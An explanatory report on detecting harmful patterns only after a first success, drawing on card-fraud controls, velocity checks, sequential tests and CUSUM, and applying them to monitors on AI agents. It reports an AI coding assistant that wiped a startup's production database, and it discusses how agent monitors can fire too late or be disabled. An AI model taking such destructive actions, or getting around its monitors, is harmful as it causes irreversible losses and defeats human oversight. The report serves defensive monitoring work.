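# Whether a harmful pattern can be detected only after the first instance succeeds

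## What does it mean to detect a harm only after it has succeeded once?

Many safeguards work by blocking acts that resemble a harmful one that has already gotten through. Fraud checks on payment cards are the best-known example. Developers now put similar monitors on AI agents, which are programs that act on their own, for instance by running code, changing records or making payments.

A thief might use a stolen card number to spend $80 at an online shop, and the payment might clear. A second purchase of the same size might clear a few minutes later. The third completes a run of quick purchases unlike anything the owner usually buys, so the bank's software refuses it. Something similar happened to a respondent in Alashwali, Chandrashekar and colleagues' *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of 150 American victims. The respondent never reported the fraud and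 explained, "I only lost a few dollars because the other transactions were declined."

An *instance* is one harmful act, such as one fraudulent payment or one unauthorised action by an AI agent. A *harmful pattern* is a recognisable series of instances with a common source or method. The *first success* is the first instance that achieves its harmful effect. The *alarm* is the moment when a monitor or a person flags the activity as harmful, and the *response delay* is the time from the alarm until further instances become impossible. In the card case, the alarm comes with the third purchase, and the response delay is practically zero because the software that raises the alarm also refuses the payment.

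Detecting a harm sometimes requires that it first succeed once, but not always. Nobody can recognise a series from a single act, but a bank can refuse a payment without having recognised a series. It can also recognise a series from failed attempts, or from what the same thief did with other people's cards.

### Four outcomes

An attempted series of harmful acts can end in four ways.

- **Blocked beforehand:** no instance succeeds.
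- **Stopped in the act:** at least one instance succeeds, but the alarm comes while others are still on the way, and someone or something cuts them off.
- **Found afterwards:** the series has run its course before anyone notices.
- **Never found:** nobody connects the harm to its cause, or nobody notices the harm at all.

Banks often block fraudulent payments before any money is lost. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. (Unauthorised fraud means payments the account holder did not approve.) This figure is a share of money, and it presumably includes payments refused after the same thief had already succeeded, so the share of thieves who got nothing is probably lower. The trade body's intelligence unit also passed about 2.8 million compromised card numbers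 back to card issuers that year so that they could act before thieves spent the money. Even then, someone first had to detect that the numbers had been stolen.

Many frauds still succeed. UK Finance counts a case only if it caused a loss, so each of the 3.8 million unauthorised fraud cases in 2025 includes a first success. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 1.64 million unauthorised cases in the first half of 2026, down 17% from a year earlier, with losses of £343.5 million.

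Half of the fraud victims in Alashwali and colleagues' survey first found the fraud on a card or account statement, and about 35% learned of it through an alert from their bank or card issuer. Among those who learned through a notification of some kind, 70% knew within an hour of the fraudulent payment, compared with 39% of those who found it on a statement. The researchers suspect the 39% figure is too high, because some respondents may have counted from when they opened the statement.

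Tests of AI monitors often don't distinguish between stopping a harm and finding it afterwards. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual safety benchmarks for agents give a single verdict on a completed run, so a monitor that flags step 8 scores the same as one that flags step 48. Its own test uses 9,429 runs by coding agents, marks the first harmful step in each harmful run, and measures how many of a monitor's detections fall on that step or within the next three. A monitor with 847 fixed rules caught 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those detections fell inside the window, about what random timing would give. More than three-quarters came before the first harmful step, so they were false alarms that happened to occur in harmful runs. Language models wrote these runs based on real incidents, so the percentages may not carry over to live agents.

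*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank has only enough investigators to check a small share of its alerts, and that it learns an unflagged payment was fraudulent only if the customer reports it. Some customers rarely read their statements, so some fraud goes uncounted and published fraud totals are a lower bound.

A case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, gives some idea of what can stay below that bound. Over four years, a group put more than $10 million in bogus charges on the cards of over a million people, according to Finextra's *Fraudsters pocket 10 million in four year micro payment scam*. Each victim was charged once, for between 20 cents and $10 according to American Banker's *FTC Halts $10 Million International Micropayment Card Scam*, and most either missed the charge or did not think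 it worth disputing. The series of charges appeared only in the accounts of the 16 dummy companies that collected the money. The outcome therefore depends partly on whose records one looks at, since the harm belongs under "never found" for most cardholders but under "found afterwards" for the scheme as a whole.

### Why a first success gets through

Three different things can let a first success through, and they call for different remedies.

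The plainest obstacle to catching a harm the first time is cost. People in the European Economic Area made about 111 billion card payments in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Spending one minute checking each payment would occupy roughly a million full-time staff. The fraud they were looking for would total €1.3 billion, or about €1,300 a year per employee, which is far less than their wages. So software makes the first decision, while the payment is in progress. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) puts the time available at about a tenth of a second. Banks also set the software to avoid refusing genuine customers, which leaves much of the fraud to slower checks after the money has moved. Where cost is the obstacle, a bank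 could have fewer first successes if it spent more or annoyed more customers.

Sometimes, though, the event itself looks ordinary. An $80 purchase by a thief and an $80 purchase by the owner can leave nearly identical records. UK Finance describes the same difficulty with investment scams, in which the victim is talked into paying a fake adviser and the early payments are often small and unremarkable. Detection is harder still because fraud is rare. About 17 million of those 111 billion card payments were fraudulent, or one in 6,500. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments would raise about 65 false alarms for every fraudulent payment. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has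 to be.

Hiring more investigators helps less here, because an investigator who opens the record sees the same ordinary purchase. More evidence helps, and the next purchase often supplies it. Nguyen and colleagues trained one model on a payment and the payments before it, and another that also used the payments after it. The second model caught more frauds, but it had later payments to use only because the thief or the owner had kept using the card.

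In the remaining case, nobody has seen this kind of harm before. Some intrusion detectors match network traffic against the known marks of past attacks. They are precise on those attacks but, as *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) puts it, "fail entirely against novel variants". Other detectors model normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. They can catch a new attack the first time, but they raise more false alarms because most unusual events are harmless. A defender who wants protection against unfamiliar harm therefore again has to find rare harmful events among ordinary ones.

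### What a late alarm costs

A simple formula gives the loss when the alarm comes after the first success:

L = h(k + rd)

Here *h* is the harm per instance, *k* is the number of instances that have succeeded by the time of the alarm, *r* is the number of instances per hour, and *d* is the response delay in hours. The product *rd* is the number of further instances that succeed between the alarm and the stop.

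Suppose a card thief spends $80 at a time, a realistic amount given that the EBA and ECB put the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 at €76. The third payment clears and sets off an alarm, so *k* = 3. An employee needs half an hour to block the card (*d* = 0.5), and the thief makes two purchases an hour (*r* = 2). One more payment gets through in that time, so the loss is 80 × (3 + 1) = $320. If the software had refused the third payment, as in the opening case, *k* would be 2 and *d* would be zero, for a loss of $160.

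If a thousand AI agents shared a fault and each performed one harmful action a minute, the same half-hour delay would let through 30,000 further instances. At $80 each, the loss would be $2.4 million. Even at one cent each, it would be $300, nearly the whole loss on the stolen card. This is a worst case because it assumes every action is harmful, but if only one in a hundred were, there would still be 300 further instances. Limiting the worst case to one further instance, as with the card, would require cutting the response delay to 0.06 seconds, which is less time than the bank's software has to judge one payment and too little for a person to respond.

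For fast agents, then, most of the loss comes from *rd*, so it matters what makes up the response delay *d*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes four steps: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Every step after detection adds to the delay, unless an automatic limit acts on the warning before anyone understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes software. The agent's code may reach a product between the detection of bad behaviour and the agent's removal, which would then come too late to prevent the harm. The paper's remedy is to hold back everything the agent writes until it has passed review, which aims for the first outcome (blocked beforehand) instead of the second.

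Real delays with cards are much longer than half an hour. In the payment data that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. At two purchases an hour, the formula gives 48 further payments and a loss of about $4,000 for a full day's delay. Yet the average loss per defrauded card in the UK was £158 in 2025, or two to three payments of typical size. The two sets of data cover different cards, but a gap this wide probably means that *r* does not stay constant. Thieves tend to use a card in a short burst, and later attempts run into refusals and spending limits. The formula is most reliable over short delays, or where there is good reason to think the rate will hold, as it may well for a faulty agent in a loop for as long as it runs.

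### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one value of *h* for every instance, but some harms grow. In investment scams, for example, the victim's payments tend to get larger as trust builds. If the four payments in the card case had doubled each time, from $80 to $640, the total would have been $1,200 instead of $320. When harm grows this way, the last few instances make up most of the loss, so a slightly earlier alarm prevents much more loss than the formula predicts.

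A full refund restores the money lost to fraud but doesn't undo the psychological harm. In Alashwali and colleagues' survey, 109 of the 129 people who reported the fraud to their bank or card issuer got all their money back. But of all 150 respondents, 111 said the fraud had affected them psychologically at the time, while 70 said it had affected them financially. The researchers found no relationship between the size of the loss and the psychological effect.

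The formula's third and more serious omission is the possibility that no alarm ever comes, or that by then nobody can act on it. This happens when a fire burns through the smoke alarm's cable, and it would happen with any first instance that disables the monitor or the people who respond to it. In such cases, *k* has no final value and *d* never ends.

A single act can also do all the damage at once. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's live production database during what should have been a routine task. Felicia and colleagues open their paper with this case. They write that the assistant's actions looked harmless until the damage was done, and they call the damage irreversible. In the formula *k* is 1 and *rd* is zero, so the loss is *h*, and a faster response to the alarm would not have reduced it.

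When a harm can be detected only after it has succeeded once, it matters whether the failure is *recoverable*, meaning that people can absorb or repair the total damage and that the means of detection and repair still work afterwards. Card fraud usually meets both conditions, because the bank refunds the customer and its fraud checks keep working. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that giving an AI system tools changes which errors are recoverable. A chatbot's user can read a wrong answer and discard it, but an agent may already have deleted a record or sent a payment, often with no trace of the guess it acted on.

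Whether catching a pattern after its first success is enough depends on the harm as well as the detector. Suppose two companies run the same agent under the same monitor, and in both the agent deletes the company's database before the monitor raises an alarm. The company with a backup from the night before loses a day's work, while the company without a backup may go out of business.

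## How do payment-fraud systems let one fraud through and stop the next?

A bank can act against a fraud before it approves the payment or after the money has gone. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, call these prevention and detection. They define detection as identifying a fraud as quickly as possible once someone has committed it, so it always comes too late to stop at least one payment. It can still save a lot of money, because a thief with a stolen card typically spends as much as possible before anyone notices and stops the card.

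### Five layers of control

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a five-layer system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs.

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, whether the card is active, and whether the payment fits the balance and the spending limit. This takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent, such as an internet payment on an unsecured website. Investigators write these rules by hand. The rules use only the details in the payment request, not the card's history, and they leave the card active.
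3. Scoring rules, also written by hand, do use the history. A payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent might get a fraud score of 0.95.
4. A classifier, which is a statistical model trained on past payments, estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators look at the most suspicious payments, phone the cardholders, and block any card that a thief has used.

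The bank approves the payment after the blocking rules and before the scoring rules, so everything that depends on the card's history happens after the payment has gone through. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, which draws on the same research, says that scoring at that stage is meant to "potentially block the card and prevent additional frauds".

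Suppose a thief uses stolen card details for an $80 purchase. The card is active and the account has enough money, so the purchase passes the terminal checks. No blocking rule applies, and the bank approves the payment. The software then compares the purchase with the owner's habits and gives it a high fraud score. An investigator phones the owner, who doesn't recognize the purchase, and blocks the card. When the thief tries again, the terminal refuses the payment because the card is no longer active. The simplest check in the system can stop the second fraud only because the slower layers have changed the card's status.

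Some layers are impractical to run before approval, even though running all five then would be better. Summarising a card's history can take a lot of computing, and a phone call takes far longer than a customer will wait at a till. Blocking rules also have to be very precise, since each false alarm at that stage turns away a genuine customer.

Banks divide the work at different points. In the report's opening case, the third purchase was refused immediately, which is possible only if the software can check recent purchases before it approves the next one. A text message can also replace the phone call. The Fraud Detection Handbook mentions newer systems that text cardholders directly about very high-risk payments. This shortens the response delay, although too many messages could make customers lose trust in the bank.

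### The velocity check

A *velocity check* is a rule that counts events sharing an identifier within a time window and acts when the count passes a limit. It works as follows:

1. Read the identifier from the new event, for example the card number or the device that sent the payment.
2. Add the event to the record, and count all events with the same identifier in the window, say the past hour.
3. If the count is at or below the limit, let the event through.
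4. If the count is above the limit, act: refuse the payment, demand extra proof, or alert a person.

One use is against *card testing*, in which a criminal tries many card numbers on small payments to learn which ones work. *The Threat of Account Testing to Payment Security* (2020), a bulletin from the card industry's security council (PCI SSC) and a US non-profit that fights cybercrime (NCFTA), gives an example with 10,000 attempts an hour. If only 2% succeed, the criminal finds 200 working cards an hour, or 4,800 a day.

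Suppose an online shop faces this attack and allows five payments per card per hour. The limit stops none of the attempts, because each uses a different card. If the shop counts payments per device instead, and all the attempts come from one device, it refuses the sixth attempt about two seconds after the attack begins. The first five attempts have roughly a one in ten chance of including a working card. Refused attempts also count toward the limit, so the device stays blocked for as long as the attack continues.

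The shop could also count payments across all its customers. If it normally receives 300 payments an hour and banks decline 15 of them, it might set a limit of 600 payments an hour or 50 declined payments an hour. The table compares the four options.

| What the shop counts | Limit per hour | Test attempts before the limit takes effect | Working cards found by then (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments per card | 5 | Never takes effect | 200 every hour |
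| Payments per device | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| All payments | 600 | 300 | 6 |
| All declined payments | 50 | About 36 | 0.7 |

Counting declined payments works well because card testing produces so many. A shop-wide limit on declines also works if the criminal keeps switching devices. But refusing every payment once the shop reaches that limit would turn away honest customers too, so a milder action makes more sense. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) suggests visual puzzles that automated software struggles to solve. It also recommends watching for several cards that share one email address and one device.

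Counting attempts by card is the right choice against a different attack, in which a criminal has one card number and guesses its security code, because every guess uses the same card number. Visa's *Protect Against Account Testing and Fraudulent Authorizations* (2016) describes this attack as easier to spot and impede than account testing, for instance by limiting the number of declined payments.

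If the criminal spreads the attack over many shops, no single shop sees all of it. PCI SSC and NCFTA therefore also advise payment processors and card-issuing banks to watch for unusual activity across whole blocks of card numbers.

A velocity check with a good identifier will often stop card testing before the first success, because the failed attempts reveal the attack. A thief who already has one card's correct details produces no failed attempts, so the first evidence of fraud may be a successful payment.

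### How many defrauded cards the investigators find

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how well a classifier can choose which cards investigators should check, assuming they could check 100 cards a day. The researchers used two sets of online payments by European cardholders, 21.8 million from September 2013 to January 2014 and 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. Roughly 0.2% of all these payments were fraudulent.

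They also excluded card numbers from the classifier's inputs. Otherwise, it could have learned that a certain card was compromised and easily detected later frauds on that card. A system in actual use would have no such frauds to detect, because the bank blocks the card as soon as it detects one fraud.

A classifier learns from *labelled* payments, which somebody has marked as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators supply labels quickly, but only for the cards they check. For all other payments, the bank waits to see whether the customer complains. The researchers assumed that a payment counts as genuine if the customer hasn't complained within seven days.

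Their method trains one classifier on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older labels, then averages the two probabilities. In the "sliding-window" version, each day's training drops the oldest day of data and adds the newest available. On the 2014–2015 data this version reached an *alert precision* of 0.77 and a *card precision* of 0.37, the best results among the sliding-window methods. If *k* is the number of alerts or cards that investigators can check in a day, the two measures are:

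alert precision = fraudulent payments among the *k* most suspicious payments / *k*

card precision = defrauded cards among the *k* cards checked / *k*

With *k* = 100, an average day has 77 frauds among the 100 most suspicious payments but only 37 defrauded cards among the 100 most suspicious cards, because one card can have several fraudulent payments. Suppose the 77 frauds come from 20 cards, and the other 23 payments are genuine purchases on 23 more cards. Those 100 payments cover only 43 cards. To reach 100 cards, the investigators check the next 57 in the ranking and find 17 more defrauded cards, for a total of 37.

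Card precision better reflects what investigators accomplish, since one phone call deals with every payment on a card. The gap between the two figures may also mean that the classifier is best at spotting cards that already have several frauds on them. The researchers don't report how many payments the thief had made before each detection, so we can't tell from their results. Neither measure counts the money saved.

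Neither measure can always reach 1. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* describes a simulated day on which 26 of the 100 most suspicious payments were fraudulent, a score of 0.26. Only 55 frauds were left to find that day, so a perfect ranking would have scored 0.55.

On real data, the number of cards investigators can check is usually the tighter limit. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* uses a dataset with about 400,000 payments and 300 defrauded cards a day. Investigators who check 100 cards a day can find at most 100 of the 300, and with the very simple model in that chapter they found about 10. Most of the defrauded cards therefore stayed usable unless the owner complained or another check caught them.

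### Why late labels matter

The experiment gives a rough estimate of how much a week's delay in labelling reduces precision. On the 2014–2015 data, a classifier trained only on labels at least a week old had a card precision of 0.25. Another, trained on all the payments from the most recent week as if someone had labelled each one immediately, reached 0.30, or five more defrauded cards for every hundred checked. It did so with slightly less data (seven days instead of eight). The researchers attribute the difference to changes in how thieves and customers behave, which make old examples less useful.

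The researchers' combined method did better than either method alone because it gave extra weight to what investigators had just found. It still worked with a longer delay, with a card precision of 0.38 when the researchers raised the delay to 15 days and doubled the training period to 30 days. Recent findings can apparently make up for slow complaints, at least in these data.

Some labels are also wrong. If a customer overlooks a fraudulent charge, the bank eventually records it as genuine. The classifier then learns from it as an example of ordinary spending, which can make the next fraud harder to detect. The micropayment scheme described earlier would have produced many such examples.

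Late labels matter most when criminals invent a new method. Scoring rules miss it, and a classifier may miss it too until labelled examples arrive. By then the method may have succeeded on many cards, even if the thief gets only one payment from each. Blocking a card prevents further fraud on that card, but the same method can still work on others.

British payment-fraud systems seem to cut a series of frauds short without preventing most first successes. According to the trade body UK Finance, card-fraud cases rose by 44% between 2018 and 2025, while total losses fell by 11% and the average loss per case fell from £256 to £158. Faster blocking probably doesn't explain the whole change, since UK Finance credits extra identity checks, such as one-time passcodes, with reducing the average loss.

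### Frauds that blocking the card does not stop

Blocking a card saves nothing if the thief needs only one payment. As with the deleted database, the whole loss is *h*, which here is the size of that payment. The only remaining protection is whatever limits *h* in advance, such as the balance and the spending limit that the terminal checks.

Many bank-transfer frauds involve only one payment. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for goods that never arrive. UK Finance counted 175,809 of these cases in 2025, involving 262,876 payments, or about 1.5 per case. Since every case has at least one payment, at least half the cases must have had exactly one. In those cases the bank had no second payment from the same account to stop, but it could still use the fraud report to protect the scammer's next victim.

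Faster transfers give banks less time to stop fraud. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to settle transfers within ten seconds, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. An investigator who needs five minutes to phone the customer can't finish before the transfer settles. The magazine cites European Banking Authority (EBA) assessments that put the fraud risk of instant transfers at up to ten times that of standard ones. A bank that notices a fraudulent transfer can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, and British banks have a shared system for doing this quickly, but the request is useless once the money has been moved elsewhere.

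Slow fraud is a particular problem for velocity checks. A limit of five payments an hour permits 120 evenly spaced payments a day, indefinitely. Lowering the limit catches slower fraud but also blocks more genuine customers. Romance scams, in which a criminal feigns a relationship and then asks for money, are also slow. They average 9.7 payments per case in the UK figures, and the first payments are usually small. The bank has many chances to stop later payments, but the victim makes them willingly and may ignore its warnings.

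*Bust-out fraud* exploits trust more directly. Someone builds a good credit record, draws the whole credit line, and disappears without repaying. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how criminals do this with *synthetic identities*, which combine invented details with real ones such as another person's Social Security number. The criminals make small purchases and pay them off for months or years, so the lender sees a reliable customer and raises the credit limit.

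The final spree can exceed that limit. In the Federal Reserve's example, a fraudster who has spent a $20,000 credit line appears to pay it off, and the lender makes the credit available again before the payment bounces. The fraudster spends another $20,000 and leaves with $40,000 in cash or goods. The lender often realises the customer was fictitious only when its debt collectors can't find a real person.

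Nearly every layer of control fails against synthetic identity fraud. The card is active, the spending is within the limit, and the account's history makes the fraudster look legitimate. An investigator who phones the cardholder to check a purchase reaches the fraudster. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company whose figures the Federal Reserve cites, estimated that models built for ordinary identity theft missed 85% to 95% of potential synthetic applicants.

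Each repayment lowers the lender's suspicion and raises the amount it could lose, so the first fraud succeeds when trust and credit are both at their highest. Anyone who grants more power in response to good behaviour runs a similar risk if that behaviour could be preparation for misusing the power.

A lender may not learn much from the loss, either. Lenders often record a bust-out as an ordinary unpaid debt, because their records show only that the customer stopped paying. They then have no reason to look for linked accounts, such as others with the same address or Social Security number. Credit bureaus delete the record of the debt after seven years, and the fraudster can then try to use the same identity again.

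### Who pays for the first fraud

Banks can tolerate letting a first fraud through partly because fraud losses are small compared with total spending. British card fraud came to £594.9 million in 2025, or about 6p for every £100 spent. That is a small amount when spread over all card users, but some victims would be ruined if they had to bear their own losses, so the system also depends on refunds.

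Victims of unauthorised card fraud in Britain almost always get a refund. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reports that customers got a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases.

The cost of a fraud can fall on someone other than the bank that issued the card. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports how fraud losses on US debit and prepaid cards were divided in 2023, based on issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. Merchants bore 49.9% of the losses, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. Merchants bore 65.1% of losses on payments made without the physical card, which include most online purchases.

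In 2011, US cardholders bore under 2% of fraud losses. Much of the increase since then comes from prepaid cards, whose holders bore 56.3% of the fraud losses on those cards. But even excluding prepaid cards, cardholders' losses rose relative to spending between 2021 and 2023, according to a February 2026 briefing from the Kansas City Fed. The claim that customers don't pay for card fraud is therefore much truer in Britain than in the United States.

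Victims of transfer scams have weaker protection because they approved the payments themselves. British victims lost £576.4 million to these scams in 2025 and got £354.3 million back, or 61%. Since October 2024, rules have required banks to refund many of these losses up to £85,000. In the first year, victims recovered 88% of the losses the rules covered. The 61% figure is lower partly because it includes payments outside the rules, such as transfers abroad. Victims of investment scams lost an average of about £14,900 per case and recovered 48% of the total. According to the EBA, customers across the European Economic Area bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to transfer fraud in 2024.

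Liability also affects how much anyone will spend to stop the first fraud. An issuer that bears 28% of the losses gains, on average, 28 cents for each dollar of fraud it prevents. If preventing that dollar costs 50 cents in staff time and annoyed customers, the issuer loses money, even though merchants, cardholders and issuers together would gain. Bolton and Hand point out that concern for its reputation may push an issuer to do more, because customers lose trust in a card that thieves can easily use.

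Refunds themselves don't prevent fraud, because they shift the loss from victims to banks while the scammers keep the money. Victims of British purchase scams recovered 78% of their losses in 2025, up from about 62% the year before, yet the total lost to these scams rose by 20%.

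## How many events does it take to tell a harmful pattern from ordinary activity?

When a bank approves a thief's first two purchases and refuses the third, the third may look no more suspicious than the others. The bank refuses it because the evidence of fraud has accumulated over all three. The number of events needed to raise an alarm depends on how rare the harm is and how much evidence each event adds.

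Suppose that one account in 500 on a platform is used for harm, and that everything this account does belongs to one harmful pattern. If all accounts are equally active, one event in 500 is harmful. This is the *base rate*, the probability that an event is harmful before considering any evidence about it. Suppose also that each of the account's events has a feature that is ten times as common among harmful events as among ordinary ones. This factor of ten is the feature's *likelihood ratio*.

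Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds that the account is harmful start at 1 to 499. One event raises them to 10 to 499, a probability of 10/509, or about 2%. A second event raises the odds to 100 to 499 (17%), and a third to 1,000 to 499 (67%). If the platform wants its alarms to be right at least half the time, it has to wait for the third event. By then two instances have succeeded, and so has the third unless the software can check an event before it takes effect.

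The same calculation gives the number of events needed in other cases. The middle row uses the share of European card payments that were fraudulent in 2024.

| Base rate | Events needed at a ratio of 2 | At a ratio of 10 | At a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 in 6,500 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 6 | 3 |

Weak evidence increases the number of events needed more than rarity does. Making the harm 2,000 times rarer only doubles the number at a ratio of 10. Lowering the ratio from 10 to 2 roughly triples the number in every row.

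### When one event is enough

A single event is enough if its likelihood ratio is above 499. For example, an event with a feature found in half of all harmful events would qualify if fewer than one in 998 ordinary events had that feature. The event can look unremarkable, as long as ordinary activity almost never produces it.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, even one well-documented report can count as a warning sign, particularly if the reported illness is extremely rare in people who don't take the drug, or if it comes back when the patient takes the drug again.

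One instance is sometimes enough to detect a harmful pattern, but detection requires a second when each instance, seen alone, resembles too many ordinary events.

### Wald's sequential test

Unlike in the opening example, some real harmful events lack the telltale feature. Suppose that half of harmful events have it and 5% of ordinary events do. An event with the feature still has a likelihood ratio of 10, while an event without it has a ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which is weak evidence that the account's activity is ordinary.

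The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a procedure for evidence that arrives one piece at a time:

1. Choose the share of ordinary accounts that the test may wrongly flag (α) and the share of harmful accounts that it may miss (β).
2. Set an upper limit of about (1 − β)/α and a lower limit of about β/(1 − α).
3. Start at 1 and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new event.
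4. Flag the account if the product reaches the upper limit, clear it if the product falls to the lower limit, and otherwise wait for the next event.

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 90 and 0.10. Two events with the feature bring the product to 100, which flags the account. Four events without it bring the product to 0.08, which clears it.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high here, as it was for card payments. Among 500 accounts, the test would flag about five ordinary ones and catch the harmful one 90% of the time, so only about 15% of its alarms would identify the harmful account. Wald also showed that an ordinary account's chance of ever reaching a product of *R* is at most 1/*R*. An upper limit of 499 would therefore cause at most one false alarm, on average, among the 499 ordinary accounts, which agrees with the calculation from Bayes' rule.

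Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the account is harmful or ordinary. The proof assumes that events are independent and that the probability of each event is known for both kinds of account. Under these assumptions, a different rule for when to stop can't make the alarm come earlier on average. An earlier alarm requires either more false alarms or more evidence from each event.

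### Page's CUSUM

Wald's test assumes that an account is harmful or ordinary from the start. A stolen card was honest until the theft, and its honest history would count in the thief's favour. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, dealt with this in 1954 with the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its modern form:

1. Start the sum at zero.
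2. For each new event, add the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *b*.

In the running example, an event with the feature adds 2.30 and an event without it subtracts 0.64. A threshold equivalent to a ratio of 499 is 6.21. If a thief takes over a card after its second purchase, the sum might develop like this:

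| Purchase | Made by | Has the feature | Change | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | No | −0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | Owner | No | −0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | Thief | Yes | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| 4 | Thief | No | −0.64 | 1.66 |
| 5 | Thief | Yes | +2.30 | 3.96 |
| 6 | Thief | Yes | +2.30 | 6.27 (alarm) |

Without the reset in step 3, twenty honest purchases that lacked the feature would have left the sum at −12.8, and the thief would have needed nine purchases in a row with the feature to set off the alarm, instead of three. The reset would also deny a bust-out fraudster the benefit of months of careful repayments, at least in the fraud score. A velocity check is similar to the CUSUM but cruder, because it gives every event the same weight.

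### The trade between false alarms and delay

A short formula gives the approximate number of harmful events before a CUSUM alarm:

expected delay ≈ b / D

Here *b* is the threshold, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach. *D*, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the average amount that a harmful event adds to the sum, before any resets. It measures how different harmful events look from ordinary ones. If they look identical, *D* is zero and no number of events is enough to tell them apart.

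This delay is counted in events and ends at the alarm. It largely determines *k*, the number of successful instances in the report's loss formula. The response delay *d* is separate and follows the alarm.

If every harmful event had the feature, *D* would be 2.30 and the delay would be 6.21/2.30 = 2.7 events, which rounds up to the three found earlier. When only half of them have it, *D* is (0.5 × 2.30) − (0.5 × 0.64) = 0.83 and the delay is about 7.5 events. At $80 a purchase, the loss rises from $240 to about $600.

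Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A CUSUM with threshold *b* processes at least *e*^*b* ordinary events, on average, before it raises a false alarm.

| Ordinary events per false alarm (at least) | Threshold | Delay if all harmful events have the feature | Delay if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
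| 500,000 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 15.8 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth requires one more harmful event in the third column and nearly three more in the last. That may be worthwhile for a busy platform. With a million ordinary events a day, the limit is 2,000 false alarms a day in the first row and two in the last.

The formula is least accurate when the threshold is low. Xie and colleagues simulated a stream of random numbers whose average rises slightly, from 0 to 0.1, after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later, although the formula gives about 400. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

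Strong evidence can make the delay very short. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) after that point supplies 3.5 units of evidence. If the detector is allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

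A monitor tuned to catch a series of harmful acts early, such as a CUSUM, may be worse than a simpler one at catching the first act. The Shewhart chart, an older method, judges each observation alone. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. It is slower on average to detect subtle changes because it doesn't use evidence from earlier events.

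The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, shows how long detection can take when each event looks ordinary. Most of his victims were older women, and a death in that group seldom seems suspicious. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart of deaths among his patients could in theory have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, just before he killed his 65th victim and 13 years before his arrest, but in practice nobody had the data.

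A later study tested the method on 1,009 family doctors, using records from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a more recent British public inquiry, the method would have flagged him in these data about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. If the same proportion held for the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the method would have cast suspicion on about 300 innocent ones.

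### A minimum of three reports in drug safety

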